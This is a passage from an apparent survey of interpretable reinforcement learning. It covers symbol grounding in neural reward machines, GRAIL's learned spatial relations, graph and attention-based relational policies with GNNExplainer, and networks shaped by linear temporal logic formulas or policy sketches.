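*Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) studies the same problem in reinforcement learning. In one experiment, an agent moves around a grid containing a pickaxe, a gem, a door and a lava cell. The agent is given a formal description of its task, but not of what the items look like. The description is a small machine that changes state when the agent reaches an item, and each state has a reward. A neural network, the grounder, takes the current image and outputs a probability for each of five symbols: the four items and "empty". The machine uses these probabilities to update its estimate of the task's progress and predict the reward. Training adjusts the grounder until the predicted rewards match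 the real ones. The policy receives the image and the machine's estimated state.

The agents earned nearly as much reward as agents given the correct symbols from the start, especially in an easier version of the task that used coordinates instead of images. Recurrent networks that learned from rewards alone generally did much worse.

But rewards don't always determine what the symbols mean. For example, in one task the agent must visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door in any order. The reward depends only on how many of the three it has visited, so the grounder can assign their names in 3! = 6 ways without changing any prediction. The gem and the empty cells don't affect this task, so each can take either of those two names, which gives another 2 × 2 = 4 ways. In total, 24 assignments fit every possible episode, so more experience on the same task can't rule out the 23 wrong ones.

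Umili and colleagues wrote an algorithm that counts such assignments. Of the 5⁵ = 3,125 possible assignments, an average of 27 fitted their easier tasks, which consist of visits in a fixed or free order, and an average of 6 fitted the harder tasks, which also include items to avoid. They call these numbers relatively low, while Marconato and colleagues, whose team includes Umili, call the number extremely high. It is a tiny share of all assignments, but a single wrong assignment is enough to give the agent the wrong meanings for its symbols.

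Consistently swapping "gem" and "pickaxe" need not lower the agent's score in a task that requires both, because the policy still has the information it needs about how much of the task remains. Marconato and colleagues note that such a swap can cause problems when the agent reuses its symbols in a new task. But for a person reading the policy, the explanation that the agent "is going for the gem" is false from the first episode. A high return is therefore no evidence that the symbols are named correctly.

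The most direct remedy is to train on labelled examples of each symbol. Another is to train on several tasks that use the symbols differently, so that a swap that works in one task fails in another. Both take a lot of resources, and Marconato and colleagues find the less demanding methods that need no labels less reliable. Renaming the symbols after training works if the model has only shuffled them, but not if it has merged two into one. A designer can also deliberately train five to ten grounders to solve the task in different ways. If their outputs for a symbol differ, the task hasn't fixed its meaning, and a person knows not to trust that symbol.

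### GRAIL and the meaning of "left of"

The useful meaning of a relation such as "left of" changes from game to game. In Kangaroo, being left of a ladder matters only if the player is on the same platform, while in Seaquest the submarine can be left of a diver at any depth. Until recently, researchers wrote a separate function by hand for each case. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent learn these functions instead.

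GRAIL builds on BlendRL, an earlier system that mixes the action probabilities of a rule-based policy with those of a neural one. GRAIL gives each relation its own small neural network, which takes the horizontal and vertical offsets between two objects, divided by the width and height of the scene, and outputs a truth value between 0 and 1. In the ten-cell row, the offset from the enemy to the agent would be (2 − 3)/10 = −0.1. The sign gives the direction between the objects, which is missing from a plain distance.

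Reward alone might teach these networks almost anything, so Shindo and colleagues add a hint. A large language model writes a short Python function for each relation, which represents its ordinary meaning. At every training step, the system compares the learned function with the written one at 49 × 49 offsets and adds a penalty for disagreement:

total loss = policy loss + (1 − a·t/T) · k · disagreement

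The constant k sets the strength of the penalty, t/T is the fraction of training completed, and a, between 0 and 1, sets how far the penalty fades. With a = 1, the penalty reaches zero at the end of training, and the agent can then depart freely from the language model's definition.

Training has two stages because the agent can't learn which rules are useful until it has learned what their relations mean, and it learns those meanings only through the rules. In the first stage, the agent learns the relations with no enemies present, the neural policy off and the rule weights fixed. The second stage brings the enemies back, freezes the learned relations and trains the neural policy and the mixing. The table gives average first-stage returns over three training runs. Where there are two numbers, the first is for functions written by Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and the second is for functions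 written by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Source of the relations | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts' hand-written functions | 3,683 | 983 |
| GRAIL: learned, with the penalty | 3,625 / 3,540 | 981 / 874 |
| Learned from reward alone | 1,280 | 953 |
| Language model's functions, unchanged | 910 / 1,112 | 559 / 783 |
| No relations, neural policy only | 1,045 | 453 |

In Kangaroo, the hint and the learning are both needed, since either one alone gives at most about a third of the return they give together. The case for combining them is weaker in Seaquest, where learning from reward alone did nearly as well as GRAIL with Claude and better than GRAIL with GPT-4o. In Skiing, GRAIL improved on Claude's functions but did slightly worse than GPT-4o's.

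Results on the full games were more mixed. In Kangaroo, GRAIL with Claude had the highest return, 8,155, but reached the joey only 0.79 times per episode, compared with 3.48 times for BlendRL with hand-written relations. In Seaquest, BlendRL had the highest return, 4,706, but never completed the rescue of six divers. Only GRAIL completed it, about once per episode with GPT-4o.

Each learned relation depends on only two numbers, so a person can draw it as a heat map and check it. Some of the maps make sense. In Skiing, "left of the flag" came to mean to the left and slightly ahead of it, which is when a skier needs to steer. Others are wrong. In Kangaroo, Shindo and colleagues found versions of "left of the ladder" that responded to a ladder on another platform, and versions of "on the ladder" that favoured the top platform, probably because the reward there is so large. Such errors typically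 appeared when the penalty was too weak. But performance in Kangaroo also improved as the relations moved away from the language model's definitions, so too strong a penalty can limit performance. Anyone who reads a GRAIL rule also has to look at the heat maps, because the word "left" no longer describes exactly what the rule tests.

### Who supplies the objects and predicates

GRAIL learns what its relations mean, but a language model writes the rules and lists the relations they use, and *OCAtari* supplies the objects. SCoBots also use *OCAtari*, along with relation functions that people wrote. Emunds and colleagues likewise assume ready-made objects for NEXUS, a system that uses rules to choose among named skills. Many published results on readable agents therefore assume that a difficult part of the problem has already been solved.

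This affects how to read the scores. When an agent with a perfect object list beats a convolutional network that had to learn from pixels, the list may explain part of the difference. Emunds and colleagues avoid this problem by giving their comparison agents the same objects. Training times have a similar bias. SCoBots took about 7.5 hours per game to train and the convolutional agents 10.8, but Delfosse and colleagues attribute the difference to how quickly *OCAtari* extracts objects from memory.

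Some evidence suggests that these agents could cope with less accurate object detection. Delfosse and colleagues made SCoBots with neural action selectors miss objects 5% of the time and randomly shifted the rest, typically by a few pixels. Only the Kangaroo scores fell noticeably. This is encouraging, but random errors are easier to handle than systematic ones. A real detector may miss the same object in the same situation every time, and a policy could come to depend on that. Delfosse and colleagues also report that extractors trained without labels can replace *OCAtari* once an agent has finished training, although scores are lower.

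For each of the nine games, people chose which properties, relations and actions the guided SCoBots could use. Without that pruning, training in Seaquest took 25 hours instead of 9, because the number of relations grows quickly with the number of objects. Some information doesn't fit into a list of objects, such as the layout of the maze in Ms. Pac-Man. The player has to find a way through it, and the distance to a ghost is of limited use to an agent that can't tell whether there is a wall in between.

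## Building a policy from relations between objects

Before training SCoBots and GRAIL, someone had to list the relations a policy could use. A relational network needs only the objects and learns during training how each one affects the others, so nobody has to think of every useful relation in advance. However, the learned relations have no names.

### Message passing on a graph

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that link them. In a relational policy, each node is an entity described by a vector, and each edge links two entities that can affect each other directly. The graph for the ten-cell row has four nodes: the agent, the enemy, the key and the door.

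The network updates the vectors in rounds. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, write one round as three steps:

m_ij = MSG(h_i, h_j, r_ij)

M_i = AGG(all m_ij from the neighbours j of i)

new h_i = UPDATE(M_i, h_i)

The message function MSG computes a vector for each edge from the vectors at its two ends, h_i and h_j, and anything known about the relation between the two entities, r_ij, such as the distance. AGG combines the messages that reach entity i, usually by adding them, averaging them or taking the largest value in each position. UPDATE then merges the result with the entity's old vector.

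The network uses the same MSG for every edge, so what it learns about one enemy applies to all of them. AGG accepts any number of messages, and their order doesn't affect the result, so a trained network can handle more objects than there were in training.

A person could write MSG by hand so that the message is 1 if the sender is an enemy one cell to the right of the receiver and 0 otherwise. The agent would then receive 1 from the enemy and 0 from the key and the door. If AGG takes the largest value, the agent's vector records that an enemy is one cell to its right. A second enemy in cell 8 would send another 0, which would not change the largest value. A trained network goes through the same steps, but its message might be 64 numbers whose meanings nobody has defined.

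Each round carries information across one edge. If the graph linked only neighbouring items in the row, the agent's vector would depend on the enemy after one round, on the key after two and on the door after three. After the last round, the network turns the vectors into an action. It can merge them into a single vector and pass that through a few ordinary layers, or score each node and select the highest-scoring one.

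### Self-attention as message passing

Self-attention is message passing on a complete graph, in which every entity has an edge to every other entity and to itself. Each entity's message is its value vector. The receiver's query vector and the sender's key vector determine the weight of the edge, and AGG is the weighted sum of the messages. In the row, the agent's attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 are the weights of its edges to the enemy, the key and the door. A weight near zero removes an edge for that decision only.

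Within one attention head, the message depends only on the sender. The enemy sends the same value vector to the agent and to the door, and only the attention weights differ. Information about a particular pair must therefore come from the attention weight or from later layers.

### Box-World

Zambaldi and colleagues designed Box-World so that an agent has to relate objects placed anywhere in a 12 × 12-pixel room. A loose key is a single coloured pixel. A box is a pair of pixels. The right pixel is the lock, and its colour shows which key opens it. The left pixel is the content, usually another key. One box contains a gem, and the agent has to open boxes in the correct order to reach it. Each key works only once, so opening a box on a side branch makes the gem unreachable and ends the level. The agent earns 10 points for the gem and 1 for each correct box, and loses 1 for a wrong one.

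Two small convolutional layers turn the image into a grid of vectors, and the network adds each cell's coordinates to its vector. Each cell then serves as an entity. In each attention block, two to four heads pass messages between all pairs of cells, and a two-layer network processes the result for each cell and adds its output to the cell's previous vector. After the last block, the network takes the maximum of each vector component across all cells. Four more layers turn the resulting vector into probabilities for the four moves and an estimate of the state's value. The control agent has extra convolutional layers in place of the attention blocks.

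Both agents trained on levels that required opening one to four boxes. Zambaldi and colleagues then tested them on longer levels and on new combinations of keys and locks, without further training.

| Levels solved | Relational agent | Control agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same kind as in training | Over 98% | Under 75% |
| Six boxes to open | Over 88% | 5% |
| Eight or ten boxes | Over 88% | 0% |
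| New key-lock pairs | 97% | 13% |

The last test is a little easier than it sounds, because the agents had seen these pairs on side branches during training, though they had never needed them to reach the gem.

The advantage was much smaller in the strategy game StarCraft II, where Zambaldi and colleagues tested both kinds of agent on seven mini-games. The scores were equal in one and close in four others, such as 196 to 187 for collecting minerals and 303 to 295 for a battle. The relational agent was well ahead in another battle, 736 to 602, and slightly behind in collecting minerals and gas, 4,906 to 5,055. Box-World is probably close to a best case for this architecture, because it depends almost entirely on matching distant objects, which attention does easily.

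To interpret the Box-World agent, Zambaldi and colleagues looked at the attention weights of cells containing keys, locks, the gem or the agent. In one head, each key's weight fell mostly on the locks it could open. In another, it fell mostly on the agent, which might help with navigation. A key has the same colour as its lock, so the first head could have been matching colours. They repeated the analysis with an arbitrary code for each colour of key and lock, so that a matching pair no longer looked alike. The key's weight still fell on the right locks.

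This is good evidence that the network computes something like unlocks(key, lock), but it doesn't fully explain the agent's choices. A key can fit two locks, only one of which leads to the gem. The weights then show the agent's options but not how it picks between them. Zambaldi and colleagues also didn't alter the weights to see whether the agent would act differently.

They could find these patterns because they already knew where to look. If the grid keeps the room's 12 × 12 layout, it has 144 cells, and a single head computes 20,736 weights for every decision. Most link one patch of empty floor to another.

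### Searching for the edges behind a decision

*Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes attention weights on edges as a natural first layer of attribution for graph policies. But many graph networks have no attention weights, and researchers dispute whether such weights explain a policy's decisions.

GNNExplainer works on any message-passing network. Given a trained network and one of its predictions, it searches for a small sub-graph that is enough to produce the same prediction. Trying every sub-graph is feasible only for the smallest graphs. Four entities have 12 directed edges between them, which gives 2¹² = 4,096 sub-graphs, while twenty entities have 380 edges, which gives 2³⁸⁰.

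Ying and colleagues therefore give each edge a number between 0 and 1, which scales the messages that pass along it. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers to minimise

−log P(original prediction | masked graph) + size of the mask

The first term keeps the prediction intact, and the second removes edges that the prediction doesn't need. A further penalty pushes the numbers towards 0 or 1, and the edges whose numbers exceed a threshold form the explanation.

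A second mask selects the important features of the entities. The method replaces masked features with values drawn from the rest of the data. Replacing them with zero would be misleading, because a zero for "holds the key" means that the agent has no key.

The result isn't guaranteed to be the best explanation. The derivation assumes a convex objective, which is false for neural networks, and gradient descent can settle on a larger sub-graph than necessary.

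*Efficient and Interpretable Robot Manipulation with Graph Neural Networks* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to a robot arm that stacks blocks. Every block and every target position is a node, and all nodes are connected. Each node has five features: its type, its three coordinates, and whether the target is filled or the block is in place. The policy chooses a block and a target, and a separate controller moves the arm. The policy learned from 20 demonstrations with three or four blocks. With nine blocks it filled 85% to 100% of the targets, depending on which of four kinds of message passing it used.

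Lin and colleagues adapted GNNExplainer to report which edges and features mattered most for each choice. A typical explanation would be that the robot picked a block because of its relation to three other nodes, and that height was the most important feature. The important edges always started or ended at the chosen block.

The explainer also helped diagnose a failure. In a task with three stacks of three blocks, three kinds of message passing filled 88% to 100% of the targets, but a fourth, gated kind, which uses a recurrent unit to combine messages, filled only 60%. The explainer showed that the gated network relied on two coordinates, height and one horizontal position, while the two most successful networks used height and whether a target was filled. Coordinates can be enough for a single stack, but not for several stacks in different places.

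Lin and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting. But the gated network still relied on the same coordinates when they trained it on 15,000 demonstrations, so too little data can't be the whole reason.

Their tests on a real robot offer some independent support for the explanations. The robot's policy used attention, and the explainer had listed "unfilled" among that network's two most important features. When the camera data was wrong about whether a target was filled, the policy chose wrong targets, but it still worked well with errors of up to about two centimetres in the blocks' positions.

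Saulières counts this system among policies that are interpretable by design, in a category with only one other work that uses a graph network. But the explanations come from a post-hoc search. The design contributes nodes and features that people can name, so they can understand the result of the search.

Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination*, tested such explanations in simulations where three to five robots share information over a complete graph to reach their goals, pass through a gap or find a landmark. They measured whether an explanation is necessary by removing the edges it marked and recording how much the robots' outputs changed, and whether it is sufficient by keeping only those edges. GNNExplainer did best on the two measures combined, the policy's own attention weights came second, and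 a method that can only keep or delete whole edges came last.

They then retrained the policies with a penalty on the entropy of the attention weights, which measures how evenly the weight is spread. For three edges, entropy ranges from 0, when one edge has all the weight, to ln 3, or about 1.10, when the weights are equal. The agent's weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 have an entropy of 0.83. With the penalty, the raw attention weights became better explanations than GNNExplainer's.

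Performance changed little in most cases. In the gap task with four robots, however, the average reward fell from 44.5 to 32.1, although the success rate rose from 69% to 100%. All of these policies had a single attention layer, and the weights may be less informative in a deeper network.

### The contents of the messages

Even an accurate list of edges shows only which objects interact. In Box-World, a key's high weight on a lock means that information flows from the lock to the key, but that information is a vector of unlabelled numbers. It could represent the lock's position, the content of the box, or whether the box is on a side branch. Each would imply something very different about how the agent plans.

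An object's effect depends on the size of its message as well as its weight. Suppose the messages from the enemy, the key and the door in the ten-cell row are the numbers 0.1, 2 and 1. Multiplied by the weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, they contribute about 0.07, 0.5 and 0.1, so the key has the largest effect even though the enemy has the largest weight. This is less of a problem in the Box-World agent, which rescales all value vectors to the same mean and variance. Rescaling makes the weights easier to compare but doesn't make the vectors easier to understand.

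Researchers could train probes on the messages, as Bush and colleagues did with the layers of a Sokoban agent, but they would have to guess in advance what the messages might represent. A designer can also keep learned messages out of part of the decision.

*Learning Two-Step Hybrid Policy for Graph-Based Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Lin and colleagues, 2022) builds a policy from relations between objects in text-based cooking games. The state of these games is already a graph with labelled edges, such as (potato, needs, sliced) or (potato, in, player), which means the player is carrying the potato. A graph network first chooses a type of action, such as "take", "cut" or "cook", and a rule-based selector then chooses the exact action. Both parts learn from 300,000 decisions made by a conventional agent that has already mastered the training games.

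The selector depends on finding the edges that are typical of each type of action. Its importance score for an edge e and an action type k is

I_k(e) = f_k(e) × log(1 / f(e))

where f_k(e) is the share of states with that type of action in which the edge appears, and f(e) is its share of all states. With natural logarithms, an edge that appears in 90% of the "cut" states but only 20% of all states scores 0.9 × ln 5, or about 1.45. An edge that is always present scores 0, because it can't help to tell one situation from another.

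Four edges passed the threshold for cutting: the player has the object, the object needs that kind of cut, it is part of the recipe, and it is still uncut. To choose an action, the selector counts how many of these edges are present, which a person can check in seconds. If the player has an uncut potato that is in the recipe and needs slicing, "slice potato" scores 4 and "dice potato" scores 3, so the agent slices it.

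The rules also helped the agent in unfamiliar games. On the easiest level, the hybrid policy scored 100 out of 100 in new games, compared with 83.8 for its teacher. When Mu and colleagues replaced the rules with a neural selector, the score in new games fell to 70, though it was still 100 in the training games. On the second level, the hybrid policy scored 100 and its teacher 68, but on the third their scores were close, at 51.7 and 50. On the hardest level, the hybrid policy scored only 65.5 even in the training games, where its teacher scored 100.

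A reader can't see why the agent chooses one type of action over another. For example, the reader can see why it sliced the potato instead of dicing it, but not why it decided to cut something instead of cooking. The method also requires a person to sort the actions into types, and these experiments used the correct graph supplied by the game.

### Scoring which objects matter

*Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026) describes STICA, an agent that starts from images and has no labelled edges. STICA divides each image into five slots and a fixed background, and learns to predict how the slots will change. The policy and value networks each attend over the slots.

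For each slot, a small network outputs a causality score between 0 and 1, which estimates whether the object matters for the decision. STICA multiplies the output's attention to each slot by that slot's score, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Suppose the enemy, key and door in the ten-cell row had scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, and attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 as before. The adjusted weights would be about 0.88, 0.11 and 0.01.

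Nishimoto and Matsubara tested STICA in Safety Gym, a set of simulated 3D tasks in which an agent has to reach goals or press buttons among obstacles. Its average score over eight tasks was 12.4, against 10.2 for DreamerV3, the best of the other agents. DreamerV3 scored higher in one of the simplest tasks, 19.1 to 13.6. They also tested STICA without the causality scores in two tasks, and it performed substantially worse in both.

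The scores also produced clearer attention maps. The value network attended almost entirely to the target, while the policy also attended to other objects, which makes sense because the agent has to steer around obstacles. Without the scores, attention spread over many objects, including irrelevant ones.

Nishimoto and Matsubara state that they use "causality" to mean dependency between the network's inputs and outputs, not causal inference. The scores come from ordinary training, so an object that merely appears alongside the target could get a high score. The maps also average the attention weights over the network's layers, and each of the two networks has ten layers. The maps show which objects STICA gives weight to, but not what it computes about them.

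### Choosing the edges

With a complete graph, the designer doesn't have to choose edges, but the number of edges grows with the square of the number of objects. Wright and Horowitz let a designer restrict attention to chosen pairs of vehicles and sort the edges into classes. Each class has its own learned vectors, which the network adds to the keys and values. The designer can then name the class of an edge, though not the message it carries.

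The network can also learn to switch edges off. In *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026) added this ability to the architecture of Zambaldi and colleagues. For each edge, the network computes a probability and uses it to draw either a 0, which removes the edge, or a 1, which keeps it. A penalty pushes the network towards using only 5% of the possible paths from the input to the output.

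Horsch and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of each of ten video games and tested them on new levels. The sparse policies had higher average scores than ordinary attention in all ten games and higher than a convolutional network in nine. The gain over ordinary attention was large in Dodgeball (10.95 against 3.85), where the agent mostly reacts to what is nearby, and small in Maze (5.41 against 4.88), because finding a route requires most of the layout. In the Dodgeball examples they show, the sparse policy's attention stays on the agent's surroundings, while ordinary attention also picks out distant enemies. Sparse attention is therefore a rare case where making a policy easier to read also made it perform better, although its entities are still image cells rather than objects.

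A third option is to describe every object relative to a single one, the anchor. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) compared attention policies on 13 Atari games, scoring them on a scale where 1 is human level. With positions measured from the corner of the screen, attention over objects scored 0.54, below the 0.69 of a convolutional network that saw only pixels. With positions measured from the player, usually the character or paddle the agent controls, the same architecture scored 1.10. Attention over objects is therefore not enough by itself. With absolute positions, the network has to learn separately, for each part of the screen, what it means for an enemy to be on the right.

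With an anchor, the network needs only one offset per object and can recover the offset between any two objects by subtraction, but the designer has to pick the right anchor. In a game of tag, agents caught the target 22.4 times per episode with the player as the anchor, but only 0.7 times with an irrelevant moving object. Derstroff and colleagues didn't test a full graph with offsets on its edges, so it is unclear how much performance the simpler design loses, if any. *FOCI Policy* (2026) applies a similar idea to robot arms. It represents a skill as the relative motion of two objects during the short phase when they interact, and needs much less training data than earlier methods.

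### Choosing the rounds and the weights

More rounds let a policy combine relations, but they make the edges harder to interpret. In Box-World, one attention block was enough when the side branches were one box long, but the agent needed more when they were three boxes long. After the first round, the vector in the key's cell also contains information from other cells, so an edge from the key in the second round may carry information about a lock, the gem or the agent. An ordinary graph network can't express every logical property, however many rounds it uses, a limit that comes up again with value networks.

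Horsch and colleagues account for indirect influence by counting paths. In the ten-cell row with two rounds, and without attention from an entity to itself, information can get from the door to the agent in four ways: directly in the first round, directly in the second, through the enemy, or through the key. If the network removes the edge between the door and the agent in both rounds, the two indirect paths remain, so a reader who saw no edge there might wrongly conclude that the door had no effect on the agent.

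Rounds can share weights or have separate ones. The Box-World agent reuses the same weights in every block, so a head that matches keys with locks applies the same function to new inputs in each block. Separate weights allow each round to compute something different, but a reader then has to interpret each round separately.

The Box-World agent also uses the same attention blocks for its policy and its value estimate, so a strong edge between a key and a lock might matter for choosing the move, estimating the return, or both. STICA keeps the two networks separate, so its maps could show that obstacles received attention in the policy network but hardly any in the value network.

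## Wiring a network from a task formula or from named skills

The functions that a relational network learns have no names. A designer can instead write the task as a formula or a list of named skills and give the network one part for each element. A person can then read how the task breaks down before training, but it is much harder to establish that each trained part does what its name describes.

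### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes what should happen over time. Amir Pnueli introduced it in 1977 to reason about programs. Its basic units are propositions, statements that are true or false at each time step. In the ten-cell row, *key* could mean that the agent holds the key, *door* that it is at the door, and *enemy* that it is touching the enemy. LTL combines propositions using "and", "or", "not" and four operators about time.

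| Operator | When it holds | Example in the row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| next φ | φ holds one step later | *next key* is false at the start, because the key is four cells away |
| φ until ψ | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every step before that | *(not door) until key*: get the key before going to the door |
| eventually φ | φ holds now or at some later step | *eventually key*: pick up the key at some point |
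| always φ | φ holds now and at every later step | *always not enemy*: never touch the enemy |

"Until" is enough to define the last two. "Eventually φ" means "true until φ", and "always φ" means "not eventually not φ".

The task "eventually hold the key, and never touch the enemy" becomes

(eventually key) and (always not enemy)

If the agent jumps over the enemy and takes two steps right, it has the key after three moves, and the first half of the formula is then true for good. The second half remains undecided however many safe steps the agent takes, because the agent could still turn round and walk into the enemy, and one such step would make it false.

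### A network in the shape of the formula

In *Encoding formulas as deep networks*, Kuo, Katz and Barbu (2020) build a separate network for each formula. They avoid the problem with "always" by judging each formula on a sequence of fixed length.

A parser first turns the formula into a tree, with each operator above the parts it applies to. In the example, "and" is at the top with two branches below it. One branch has "eventually" above "key", and the other has "always" above "not" above "enemy". Each of these six nodes becomes a module, a small recurrent network that carries its state, a vector of numbers, from one time step to the next.

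Modules with the same label share weights across all formulas. To change the task to "eventually reach the door, and never touch the enemy", the system replaces the "key" module with the "door" module and keeps the other five. It can therefore assemble a network for a formula that did not appear in training.

The network chooses an action in four steps:

1. A feature network processes the agent's surroundings and sends the result to every module.
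2. Each parent sends its previous state to its children through a linear layer.
3. Working up from the bottom of the tree, each module updates its own state and sends it to its parent through another linear layer.
4. The network turns the new state of the top module into action probabilities and a value estimate.

This is message passing on a graph whose nodes are the words of the formula instead of objects. If every module did what its label describes, "key" would detect that the key is to the right and that the agent doesn't have it yet. "Eventually" would record that this part of the task is unfinished. "Enemy" would detect an enemy in the next cell, "not" would turn that into something to avoid, and "always" would keep applying that constraint. "And" would combine the two sides of the formula, so the agent would jump.

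Kuo and colleagues start training with short formulas. They convert each formula into an automaton, which tracks progress by moving between states. The agent never sees the automaton, only the rewards based on it. A step that the formula allows earns 0.1, and this shrinks at a rate of 0.8 while the agent stays in the same unfinished state. Breaking the formula earns −1, and reaching a state that satisfies it earns 1. In the example, touching the enemy would earn −1 and picking up the key would earn 1.

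Kuo and colleagues tested the method in two settings. The Symbol domain has no map, and the agent outputs a sequence of 15 symbols that has to satisfy the formula. Most random formulas are too easy to satisfy, so the researchers kept only those satisfied by at most one in a million sequences. The Craft domain is a small grid with resources and workshops. Most random formulas are impossible there because the agent needs time to walk, so they replaced each proposition p with "closer to p until p" and gave the agent the distances to its targets.

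The table gives the share of unseen formulas that each agent satisfied. The training formulas had up to 10 elements. The version without the tree encodes the whole formula as a single vector.

| Unseen formulas | Full network | Without the tree | Without recurrence | Formula hidden from agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Symbol, training length | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Symbol, 10 to 15 elements | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
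| Symbol, 15 to 20 elements | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Craft, training length | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Craft, 10 to 15 elements | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Craft, 15 to 20 elements | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.31 |

These results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show that the tree helped in both domains. The Craft scores need careful interpretation, because an agent that never saw the formula still satisfied nearly half of the formulas of training length. On the longest Craft formulas, an agent that encoded the formula as a single vector did no better than the one that never saw it.

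Removing the recurrent connections hurt performance the most. Without them, a module has no memory of earlier steps, but whether "eventually key" is satisfied depends on what has already happened. In Craft, the version without these connections did worse than the agent that was not given the formula.

The network also needed many training formulas. In the Symbol domain, it satisfied 65% of new formulas after training on 1,000 and 90% after training on 10,000. Kuo and colleagues fitted a curve to these results and predicted nearly perfect performance at about 24,000, but they didn't train on that many.

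### Labels and what modules learn

Kuo and colleagues don't give the network a definition of words like "eventually". Their intuition is that each module will learn the function its label names, because the same module has to work in thousands of formulas and that function should be the simplest one that fits them all. Success on new formulas is consistent with this, but they never check what any single module computes.

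The modules could also divide the task differently. Every module receives the features of the surroundings, so "eventually" could detect the key while "key" only sends a constant signal that means "key". This would be inefficient, because "eventually" would have to learn to detect every kind of item, but the agent would earn the same reward. Someone who read the "key" module's state as information about the key would then be wrong.

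Something similar happens in networks that answer questions about images and text. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) studied networks built from modules such as "find", "filter" and "count". To check the sentence "all the dogs are black", the network should find the dogs, filter out those that aren't black, and compare the two counts. In one example, the network correctly answered "false", but its "find" module had missed one of the dogs. A single module was doing both the finding and the filtering. Because training rewarded only the final answer, this happened even though the network had the correct sequence of modules.

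Subramanian and colleagues made modules' behaviour match their names much more closely, with little loss of accuracy. They trained "find" and "filter" on labelled examples beforehand and restricted what a module could do. For example, a "count" module that receives the image can do the filtering itself, but one that receives only the probability and position of each detected object has to rely on the modules below it.

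Both remedies would suit the LTL network, though Kuo and colleagues tried neither. A designer could feed observations of the surroundings only to the proposition modules, so that the "eventually" module would depend on the "key" module for information about the key. The designer could also train the "key" module on labels, which would require no extra labelling because the reward already depends on whether the agent holds the key.

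Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found that dividing small artificial networks into modules did not generally make the modules specialise. Specialisation emerged only when features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and it was more likely when the network's resources were tight. A module's label may therefore not match what the module does. The direct test would be to swap or remove the module and check whether the agent's behaviour changes as the label implies.

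### Agents that take the formula as input

Later work mostly gave up building a network in the shape of the formula. One network handles every task and receives a description of the task as an input. Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021), in *LTL2Action*, made this easier by removing the need for memory. After every step, a fixed procedure called progression rewrites the formula so that only the unfinished part remains. The rule for "until" is

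prog(φ until ψ) = prog(ψ) or (prog(φ) and (φ until ψ))

Either ψ holds now, or φ holds now and the whole requirement carries over to the next step. For "eventually key", this gives "true" if the agent has the key and leaves the formula unchanged if it doesn't. In the row, the full task is "eventually (key and eventually door), and always not enemy". Once the agent has the key, the formula shrinks to "eventually door, and always not enemy". If the agent touches the enemy, it becomes "false".

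Progression also makes the agent easier to interpret, because anyone can read the remaining formula at each step. Kuo and colleagues' network, by contrast, has to store its progress in the unlabelled states of its modules.

Progression also improved performance. On tasks with things to reach and things to avoid, with a maximum reward of 1, a recurrent network without progression averaged 0.32 and a similar one with progression averaged 0.89. A graph network that read the progressed formula as a tree averaged 0.98, and stayed at 0.98 on formulas up to twice as deep as those in training. The network without progression was inspired by Kuo and colleagues but had no separate modules, so this comparison is only weak evidence about their design.

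Vaezipoor and colleagues also explain why an agent should see the whole formula. In one of their examples, two rooms each have a blue square, but only one has a green square, and the doors lock behind the agent. If the task is "blue, then green", an agent that looks only at the first goal may get locked in the room without a green square. Such an agent succeeded in half of the episodes.

Their method works only for tasks that can end, because the agent earns its reward when the formula becomes true. "Always eventually green", which means returning to green forever, never becomes true. *DeepLTL* (2024) covers such tasks by converting the formula into an automaton and giving the policy a sequence of conditions to reach and avoid. In *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026), Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues object that DeepLTL has to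 build the entire automaton and list its successful paths before the agent can start. Their agent builds each state only when the state is reached, and labels it with the formulas that remain to be satisfied, whereas a traditional automaton only numbers its states.

*One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) returned to completing subgoals one at a time. In *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with agents that also consider later subgoals. A robot moved between coloured zones, and entering a purple zone made all the green ones disappear. On the three tasks where this mattered, the one-subgoal agent succeeded in 49% to 65% of episodes, *DeepLTL*'s agent in 78% to 89%, and Jackermeier and colleagues' own agent in 92% to 94%. Their agent describes each subgoal with a short logical formula and uses attention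 to take later subgoals into account. When the one-subgoal agent did succeed, though, it usually finished in fewer steps than the others.

If a task can be completed in several ways, Jackermeier and colleagues' agent estimates the value of each plan and follows the one it rates highest. A person can read the plans, their estimated values, the current subgoal and what the agent has to avoid. But ordinary networks produce the estimates and choose each movement towards the subgoal, so a person cannot read the reasons for either.

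All of these agents also need a detector that correctly identifies which propositions are true. If the detector wrongly indicates that the agent has the key, progression will delete that part of the task.

### Policy sketches

Work on named skills, which began before the LTL network, did keep separate modules. *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2016) gives the agent a short list of subtasks, called a sketch. The sketch for making planks, for example, is to get wood and then take it to a workshop. Each named subtask has its own neural network, called a subpolicy, which controls the agent until it chooses a STOP action. The next subpolicy on the list then takes over. A sketch can state only the order of subtasks, so it cannot express a constraint such as "never touch the enemy".

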